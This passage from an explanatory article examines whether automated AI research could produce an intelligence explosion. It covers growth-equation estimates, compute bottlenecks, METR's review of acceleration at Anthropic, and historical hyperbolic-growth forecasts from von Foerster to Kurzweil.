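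He thinks it very unlikely that engineers could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are quick. For example, an AI system may take seconds to rewrite the program surrounding it. But those loops cover a small part of what makes AI better and would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Designing a better training process takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades.

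### What the history of AI research suggests

Nothing in the equation implies that e is positive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts estimated values into the equation. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

They first estimate the size of the automated workforce. By their calculation, OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If an AI system as good as an expert needed the same number for a day's work, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, but even 2 million would be far more than the thousands of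 people AI companies employ.

Next they consider how that workforce would improve, using values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β in their supplement, so r is about 1.39 and e is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31 per cent and takes about 76 per cent as long as the previous doubling. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double the efficiency of training. The growth rate reaches ten times its initial value after 8.5 doublings. To be cautious, they add up the times for nine doublings and get about 17 months. At ten times the initial rate, a year of present-day progress takes about five weeks.

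The infinite series adds up to about 19 months, so the tenfold speed-up arrives roughly two months before the model breaks down. Short rounds matter most at this stage because, by the ninth doubling, software quality is doubling in about half a month, while long training runs currently take three months or more. Chan and colleagues list training time among the frictions that could slow the loop. They suggest that developers could keep improving a single model after its main training or use more efficient methods to train faster, but say it is unclear how much either would help.

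The result is also sensitive to e. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/e), which is about 370 when e is 0.39 but ten billion when e is 0.1. Lowering e to 0.1 also lengthens the calculated time from 17 months to about five years. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software efficiency could improve by between 6 and 16 powers of ten after full automation before it hits effective limits. That would leave plenty of room for the tenfold speed-up in the central case. With e at 0.1, software might hit its limits first, even though the equation still counts as explosive.

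### Where λ and β come from

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central values of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent credible intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning include values below 1, one as low as 0.38, while the interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The evidence therefore leans towards an explosive value, but for the first two fields it also allows for a feedback loop that fades.

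A λ of 1.40 is odd. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas the usual reason for keeping λ at or below 1 is that researchers get in each other's way. Chan and colleagues describe λ as the returns to scale on research labour, which allows values above 1. Returns could really increase if a larger field shares more tools and results, but the high value more likely comes from the way the data were put together.

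Ho and Whitfill had no direct record of research effort, so for these estimates they counted papers in each field. This count misses relevant work from other fields, such as the computer vision research that inspired the "residual connections" language models rely on. Computing power also grew rapidly over the period. If more powerful computers caused some of the gains, or made them possible, an estimate based on papers alone can include those gains in the researchers' contribution and make λ too high. Chan and colleagues warn that growth in computing power biases r upwards in this way.

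Data on output are also limited. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field and assumed that it was constant. When effort and output both grow steadily, many different pairs of λ and β fit equally well, so the data mainly determine the ratio of λ to β. The individual values are therefore less reliable than r.

Cutting λ to 1 and β to 0.72 leaves r unchanged but lowers e to 0.28, and the tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months instead of 17. The unusual λ speeds up the explosion but does not cause it. Overestimating r would be more serious, because the calculation could then show an explosion when the real loop would fade.

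Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after an AI model's main training. They also measure gains in training efficiency, which are only indirect evidence of how many AI researchers a company could run. And if one brilliant researcher can do what any number of mediocre ones can't, gains in capability would add more to research than the mathematical model accounts for.

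### When computing power runs short

Most of the calculations above leave out the computing power that AI researchers need for experiments. Ho and Whitfill included it in a second method, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. They measured research effort by combining staff and computing power, and gave computing power about two-thirds of the weight because it took about that share of the research budget. Computing power grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. Dividing the growth in software efficiency by the weighted growth of the inputs gives an r of about 0.96, just under the threshold.

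A larger correction is needed if computing power stays fixed while AI labour multiplies. Suppose research effort takes what economists call the Cobb–Douglas form, the product of computing power and labour, each raised to a power equal to its weight. If labour's weight is one third, doubling labour alone multiplies effort by only 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26 per cent. The effective r is then a third of the earlier figure, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. With the central values from Chan and colleagues, e becomes 1.40/3 − 1.01 = −0.54. The same λ and β that produced an explosion in 17 months then give a result very like the last row of the worked example, where each doubling takes longer than the one before.

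Economists measure how easily thinking can replace experiments with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Cobb–Douglas is the case where σ is 1. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough careful thought can make up for a lack of computing power. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of computing power caps research effort, however many researchers there are.

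Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* makes the first empirical estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, for leading AI companies. It infers σ from the companies' spending. If computing power gets cheaper relative to staff and a company shifts its spending heavily towards it, the two are probably substitutes. In the baseline version, they are strong substitutes. A second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and its estimate of σ is about 0, which means that adding researchers without adding computing power achieves almost nothing. The data on wages and on computing power for research are patchy, but errors in them probably affect the result far less than the choice between the two versions.

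They differ on whether researchers can learn what works in the largest models from small experiments. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If the compute needed for a useful experiment fell in proportion to A, fixed hardware would support more and more experiments, which would remove the bottleneck and return e to its original value. But better software also makes the largest training runs more efficient. Chan and colleagues note that if every useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of those runs, the two gains cancel out and the number of experiments stays the same.

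*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) offers some support for the pessimistic version. It reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. However, researchers have long extrapolated the performance of large models from very small ones, and large numbers of AI researchers might learn to do it better. Chan and colleagues regard the question as unsettled.

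Progress can be fast even when inputs are complements. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83, at which labour and computing power are mild complements. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. That rules out a singularity in the model, but a year of progress at today's rate would still take only 12 days. The estimate depends on a formula that may not hold when labour grows by many orders of magnitude. One objection is that the ratio of computing power to researchers has already changed enormously without either becoming a hard limit. This objection has less force if the scarce input is large experiments, because those need more computing power as models grow.

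Besides the chips used for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts the computing power needed to run the AI researchers and to train their successors. A shortage for either purpose could weaken the loop.

### Tasks that stay with people, and other industries

Everything so far assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do a few essential tasks, those tasks can delay the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this bottleneck by treating research tasks as complements and letting more advanced AI gradually shrink the share that only humans can do. Cheaper AI can't make up for tasks that no AI can do, so the smaller of the paper's two returns determines the outcome. The model covers only the replacement of human thinking and leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments.

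Automation in one field can also ease a bottleneck in another. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's approach to a network of sectors in which progress in one raises the productivity of research in others, and derives a condition for growth to become faster than exponential. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips can run more automated software researchers. In the model, automating research tasks counteracts the growing difficulty of finding ideas and strengthens the spillovers between sectors. A feedback loop that fades in software alone might therefore accelerate when hardware is included. Chan and colleagues read the model as showing that an explosion is possible despite hard-to-automate tasks if automation proceeds fast enough in both fields. They add that nobody has good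 data on which tasks will be hard to automate. Including hardware also brings back the problem of slow rounds, since factories take years to build.

### Why nobody expects the infinity

Ord says he isn't sure anyone in the field believes the infinity will actually happen. The modellers expect the equation to describe part of the process and to fail before the critical date. Biologists similarly model a young population's growth as exponential, knowing that limited food or space will eventually bend the curve into an S. Physicists often take a singularity in a theory as a sign that some process missing from the theory must take over before that point.

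One thing missing from Jones's equation is a limit on how much research can happen in parallel. With infinitely many researchers, it gives infinite progress immediately, even though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill describe a modification by the economist Philip Trammell in which the existing level of software limits how much a sudden increase in research can achieve. This version is more realistic but harder to estimate. Jones's original equation was meant for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, so applying it to a workforce that multiplies many times over in a few years is a long extrapolation, even while the predicted values are still finite.

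Physical limits are also missing. Jafari and colleagues translate a data centre's power supply, cooling, memory and bandwidth into ceilings on the rate of improvement. If the rate has a fixed ceiling, A can grow at most linearly. The same mathematics applies to a deliberate limit, such as a cap on power, as long as the operators enforce it.

Some infinities come only from the choice of scale, as in Hutter's chess example. Ord adds a practical case. The average time a system runs between failures becomes infinite once the system stops making mistakes, though other systems may still do harder things.

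He finds it plausible that progress will go through several phases. AI progress starts out exponential, at the pace of human research. As machines take over the research, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed, until capability approaches some limit and growth levels off. The equation with a positive e would fit only the second phase, which might be brief but still cover an enormous range of capability.

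Observers in that phase would have trouble knowing how it would end. If monthly growth rose from 10 per cent to 20 and then 30, and kept rising in equal steps, output would never become infinite in a finite time, though many would take the early figures as a sign that it would. Whether a model has a singularity depends on its behaviour at all higher levels, which measurements over a limited period cannot reveal. The danger does not depend on whether there is a singularity, because even a steady tenfold speed-up, which leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year.

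## What is measured of AI speeding up AI research

The growth equation describes a company whose AI systems do all of its research. No company had reached that point by November 2026, so nobody could test the equation directly. Companies and outside evaluators have instead measured how much of the work AI does, how much more people get done with its help, and whether models are improving faster than they used to. One of these measures can rise a lot while another rises only a little.

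Most of the evidence comes from inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and its rival OpenAI. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. That is probably right, but it leaves outsiders dependent on figures the companies choose to release.

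### How much of the work AI does

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged, or accepted into its shared software, in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Each engineer was also merging about eight times as much code as before, a figure Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The count includes all merged code, whether or not it made a model better. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint once Claude was writing so much, which is a small-scale example of the bottleneck that Thorstad warned about.

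In September, Anthropic published a measure closer to research itself, which rates how far Claude is responsible for each part of the company's AI research and development. By this rating, Claude "led" under 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, with people still supervising. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Claude's share could also grow a great deal without changing the pace of research much, as long as people still make a few essential decisions.

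OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The trade publication Help Net Security reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. That figure excludes failures, so the share of all attempts that succeeded without help was even lower. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith cites the writer Theo Jaffee, who concluded from OpenAI's data that AI couldn't yet fully automate even the smaller research tasks. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim, since interns also need supervision, but such a system falls far short of the unaided researcher in the equation.

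*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) reports an independent test in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the cases with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced much the same outcome. Two cases are very few, and authors may judge someone else's work on their own problem harshly. Still, the result is consistent with Anthropic's finding that Claude does well on a clearly specified experiment but falls well short of people when it has to choose the goal.

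### From more code to more research

In a July note, METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much a researcher's total output would rise if they produced eight times as much code. It assumed that coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, and that code and other work combine in the Cobb–Douglas form. Total output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Other assumptions about how well code substitutes for other work give factors between 2.75 and 2.91. If AI helps more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code, the range falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

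All of these figures assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. METR warns that it may not be, partly because AI systems may write longer code for the same job. If half of the new lines were padding, the first calculation would give 2 instead of 2.83. The calculation could also give too low a figure, because it assumes that AI helps only with code.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and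 a gain for one employee isn't the same as a gain for the company. In a May review, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier staff survey gave little evidence.

Controlled trials would be better, but they have been hard to run reliably. In METR's trials, AI models from early 2025 made experienced software developers slower. Newer models speed developers up, but by February 2026 METR no longer thought its trial method reliable enough to show by how much (METR, 2026).

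Even an exact measure of how much AI speeds up individual researchers wouldn't show how much it speeds up progress, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. It interprets a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring about eight times. If the relationship follows a power law that fits Redwood's guess, METR's estimates of 2.33 to 2.91 would make progress about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, and a true twelvefold gain would make it nearly three times as fast.

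### Why the time horizons no longer settle it

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and giving the same tasks to the model. The newsletter Understanding AI lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and faster when measured only from 2024.

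METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was at least 16 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail often. It has few such tasks, so a handful of results can move the estimate by many hours. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable, and a model twice as capable might also be listed as "at least 16 hours". The measure therefore became unreliable for the most capable models just as AI began to do a substantial share of the companies' research.

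Even a precise horizon would measure what a model can do, not how fast a laboratory works. The feedback loop also doesn't easily explain the faster trend since 2024, which began when Claude still wrote very little of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI offers another explanation. It tested four measures of capability and found acceleration in three. Two straight lines fitted those three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, built from a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI notes that several changes in training came at about the same time, so it can't credit reasoning alone. Such changes can speed up progress even if AI doesn't help with the research, so acceleration alone isn't evidence that the loop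 is running.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether progress there had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff numbers and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

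The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, or about two years of progress in one.

Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower than METR's because METR's includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its research pace in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document that accompanies a model). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts that card's estimate at 1.5 times or more. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, gave about 1.7 times.

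| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.5 times | Anthropic's own estimate in September |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 card | About 1.7 times | Without the newest unreleased models |
| METR, main measurement | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | AECI, with unreleased models |
| METR, other methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Different ways of analysing the benchmarks |
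| METR, all developers | 1.4 times | Models from other companies included |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) | All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |

The disagreement between METR and the September card is smaller than it looks. The low end of METR's interval is 1.5, and whether the pace has doubled depends heavily on a few models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate.

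The row for all developers is harder to explain away. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR considers two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic may have understated how good its earlier models were, which would exaggerate its recent gains. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case pooling them could mislead. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still considers the central finding significant but adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR makes the same reservation. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press quote its distinction between "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade, and "messy" ones that are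 harder to define.

The baseline also matters. METR compares the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The baseline begins nine months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. If Epoch AI is right about reasoning models, part of the baseline belongs to the older, slower trend, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

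### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, AI would add about 0.7 times the old pace and other causes would add about 0.2 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Earlier in the year, Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain Mythos. The company's records, which METR had access to, largely rule out that explanation for the acceleration as a whole. But METR still thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

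The 80 per cent figure is much less secure, because nobody ran Anthropic without AI for comparison. METR had to judge from what it could rule out, internal data and staff accounts. It found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions still play a smaller part.

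Outsiders can check little of this. METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though he found it hard to say by how much.

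Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public version. But METR says that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are both unsure how to put it together. It counts in METR's favour that, by Mowshowitz's account, its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. METR also takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic's interests are mixed, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to advertise fast progress, but its chief executive had called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

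The two organisations also disagree about the models of 15 July. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that these models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### The argument from diminishing returns

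Two months before METR published its review, the technologist Ramez Naam argued that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. According to Noahpinion's summary, he argued that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability should bring a smaller speed-up than the last, and that further progress will need exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress had sped up.

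He and METR appear to disagree on this last point because they looked at different evidence. Naam had only public evidence, and the public Epoch index has been rising steadily. METR used one company's index, which includes models the public hasn't seen. Anthropic could also speed up by catching up with its rivals and overtaking them, even if the best score from any company kept rising at the old rate. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with both findings.

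The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but object that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the one before. They also estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude from it that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. METR measured pace rather than cost, so a doubling at Anthropic is compatible with rising costs if the company's spending rises fast enough to cover them. The two do conflict over what comes next, because METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress within 12 months. METR's view is tentative because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review, and readers can't examine the analysis.

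Even if new ideas become harder to find, an explosion remains possible because better AI might supply the extra effort. In September, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. METR's result is consistent with this, since AI assistance could double the pace of research without increasing it further, while people and new chips still supply the rest of the growth.

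Smith also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the feedback to strengthen abruptly. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition to solving famous open problems within about three years, because in both fields a system can check its answers and practise thousands of times. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a human one. It would work about ten times as fast, and for all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, which gives a factor of 42 before allowing for holidays.

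Whether he is right depends largely on how much of AI research consists of problems with checkable answers. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do the engineering but still produced research that experts rejected, which suggests that much of the work doesn't have checkable answers. However, their agents ran on models that were behind the best by November. Fifty times the labour wouldn't bring fifty times the progress if the number of experiments stayed the same.

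### What the figures imply for the growth model

The data are most informative about the starting speed. At Anthropic, on tasks with clear answers, AI progress is probably between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as it was before October 2025. The data also show that one assumption of the equation doesn't yet hold. The equation uses the number of AI researchers to represent the whole research workforce, but people still choose the goals, review the code and rescue half of the longer tasks.

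These figures give only a rough idea of λ, the exponent on research labour. If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast by making researchers 2.5 times as productive, the exponent is about 0.6. If it has made them five times as productive, the exponent is 0.3, and if 12 times, as the staff estimate, it is 0.2. Redwood's guess implies 0.43. The value that Chan and colleagues used, cut to a third for fixed computing power, is 0.47. These values are at least roughly similar, but the calculation treats a benchmark index as if it measured software efficiency, and it ignores the difference between making researchers faster and adding more of them.

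With computing power fixed, an explosion would require β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, to be smaller than that exponent. Garicano and Imas give reason to think β is positive, but the dispute is about its size, which METR's comparison doesn't measure. The returns ratio therefore remains unsettled. The elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is also unsettled, because a lack of visible bottlenecks over the next 12 months is weak evidence about whether a workforce a thousand times larger would face them.

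Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training about a month or two apart, the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. These dates hint at the generation time, but training runs can overlap, and finishing earlier doesn't show that a model helped to build the next one.

Finally, METR compared one year with the 19 months before it, which gives a single ratio. That ratio could reflect a one-time shift to a faster pace or the start of a continuing acceleration. Telling them apart will take several more measurements by the same method. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

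## Extrapolating long-run growth to a date

Some arguments for a singularity start from a quantity with a long record, such as world population, economic output or the price of computing. A forecaster fits a curve to the record and extends it until growth becomes infinite, or at least too fast to follow. These arguments don't depend on machines that improve themselves. Yudkowsky's Accelerating Change school reasons this way, but the method is much older.

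### Infinite population on a Friday

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of most species because animals compete, whereas people communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger human population might grow faster than a smaller one. Their best fit was

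N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Late in 2026 the denominator reaches zero and N becomes infinite. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, and each doubling takes about half of the time that remains.

The exact day, Friday 13 November 2026, was a joke. The date had a stated uncertainty of 5.5 years either way, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, notes that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster and his colleagues also made the claim conditional, writing in the subtitle that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. For fun, they ran the formula backwards and calculated that the first human lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

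That day has passed, and the population is still finite. In the table below, the recorded figures up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the 2024 figure comes from the United Nations (2024).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
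| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

The formula's estimate for 1960 was about 8 per cent too low, close to its typical error of 7 per cent on the data used to fit it. Its estimate for 2020 was more than three times the actual figure.

### What broke the fit

Accounts differ on when population diverged from the curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the divergence from the 1960s, while IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) dates it from about 1993. But Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that population was still above the curve in 1994.

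Growth rates explain most of the disagreement. By Kremer's figures, population grew 2.0 per cent a year in the 1960s, 1.9 per cent in the 1970s and 1.8 per cent in the 1980s, whereas the formula gives 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4 per cent. Growth had stopped accelerating by the 1970s, but population was already so far above the formula's curve that it stayed above it for roughly two more decades. Anyone who checked only the total in 1990 would have found it slightly higher than the formula predicted on its way to infinity, although the acceleration behind the forecast had already ended.

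The immediate cause was a fall in births. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK. The economist Michael Kremer offers a deeper explanation, in a model that also accounts for the earlier acceleration. He assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce new technology at twice the rate. He also assumes that for most of history population rose to whatever level the available technology could feed. Together these assumptions give

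population growth rate = g × p / (1 − α),

where p is population, g is research productivity per person and 1 − α is the share of land in production. If that share is one third, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 3 per cent more people. Growth proportional to the existing population produces a hyperbola, which becomes infinite in finite time for the same reason as the explosive case of Jones's equation.

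Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Population growth was about 0.5 percentage points a year faster for each extra billion people, and in his simplest regression population size accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. That fell to 62 per cent when he weighted longer periods more heavily, but the relationship remained strong. He also found that, among regions with no technological contact, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the curve alone, because it comes from separate societies rather than a single history.

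A fuller version of the model also predicts the slowdown. Population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes gradually rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Previously, more people produced more ideas, those ideas increased the food supply, and more food led to more people. That last step stopped happening even though there was no shortage of food or ideas.

The end of hyperbolic population growth doesn't settle the question for machines. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that the slowdown depends partly on human biology and might not apply if machine intelligence could replace human labour. Companies could then use extra output to build more machine researchers without waiting for the population to grow. But that argument depends on what machines can do and how fast ideas get harder to find, and two thousand years of population data contain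 very little information about either.

In a newer fit to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, Yakovenko finds that the hyperbola fits only from about 1700 to 2000, with infinity in 2030. An earlier, slower curve would have reached infinity in 3130. He replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The decline mirrors the rise because his formula is nearly symmetrical around the peak, and there are no data from after the peak to test it. The United Nations instead expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and in *World Population Prospects 2024* it estimates an 80 per cent chance of a peak this century. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports on a new paper that dates the peak to 2056.

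### Growth in steps

As an alternative to a smooth hyperbola, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides the history of world output into periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

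The last date looks odd because in this model industry takes over very gradually. When Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years, which he interpreted as a blend of the farming and industrial rates. Output grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another transition sped up growth by a similar factor, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought this might happen within a century.

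Hanson's model fits much better than a hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7 per cent against 10 per cent, and the best-fitting hyperbola for output became infinite in 2004. However, his model has more adjustable numbers, and its forecast depends on how he joins the periods together. When he simply adds four exponentials, the error is almost the same, at 1.8 per cent, but an extra period with a doubling time of 58 years appears, and the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. The date of the next transition is no more certain, since in the model he prefers it would have come in 1976 or 1996 if industry had lasted through as many doublings as hunting or farming.

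Output data also add less to the population record than they seem to. Nobody measured output for most of the past, so the economic historian Brad De Long estimated it from population, and Hanson used his series. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post, uses De Long's estimates to list how long each doubling of output took. The first took about 1,000 years, the one ending in 1860 took 100, and the one ending in 1975 took 15. The next took 20, and the one after that is longer still. World output therefore stopped accelerating at roughly the same time as population.

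### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns concerns technology rather than people. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it approaches its limits. But as its growth slows, engineers have more reason to look for a successor, and their existing tools make the search easier. The successor starts its own S-curve from a higher point. These curves, joined end to end, form something close to an exponential.

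His main evidence is the amount of computing that a thousand dollars buys, which he plots across the twentieth century. It rose through five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He estimates that the doubling time fell from about three years to about one. This record is much stronger evidence than one covering transistors alone, because growth continued through four changes of technology.

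An exponential curve has no special date, so to get a year from the computing chart, Kurzweil has to estimate how much computing matches one human brain, or all human brains together, and find where the line crosses that level. His dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity therefore depend on the trend, on those estimates, and on the assumption that software will make good use of the hardware.

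Kurzweil's more ambitious milestone chart runs from the origin of life through the first mammals, language, farming and printing to the personal computer. One axis shows how long ago each milestone happened and the other shows how long the next one took to arrive, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil interprets as evidence that evolution and technology belong to one accelerating process.

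### Knees, milestones and straight lines

Kurzweil often places the present near the "knee" of the curve, where slow growth turns explosive. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the forecaster Theodore Modis objected that an exponential has no knee. If something doubles every year, a ten-year chart appears to turn sharply upwards around year seven. On a twenty-year chart, year seven is on the flat part and the turn appears around year seventeen. Kurzweil's phrase makes sense if it means the point at which people begin to notice the change, but that point depends on the people and the quantity, so nobody can find it from the curve. Hofstadter added that an exponential trend in technology isn't a law of nature.

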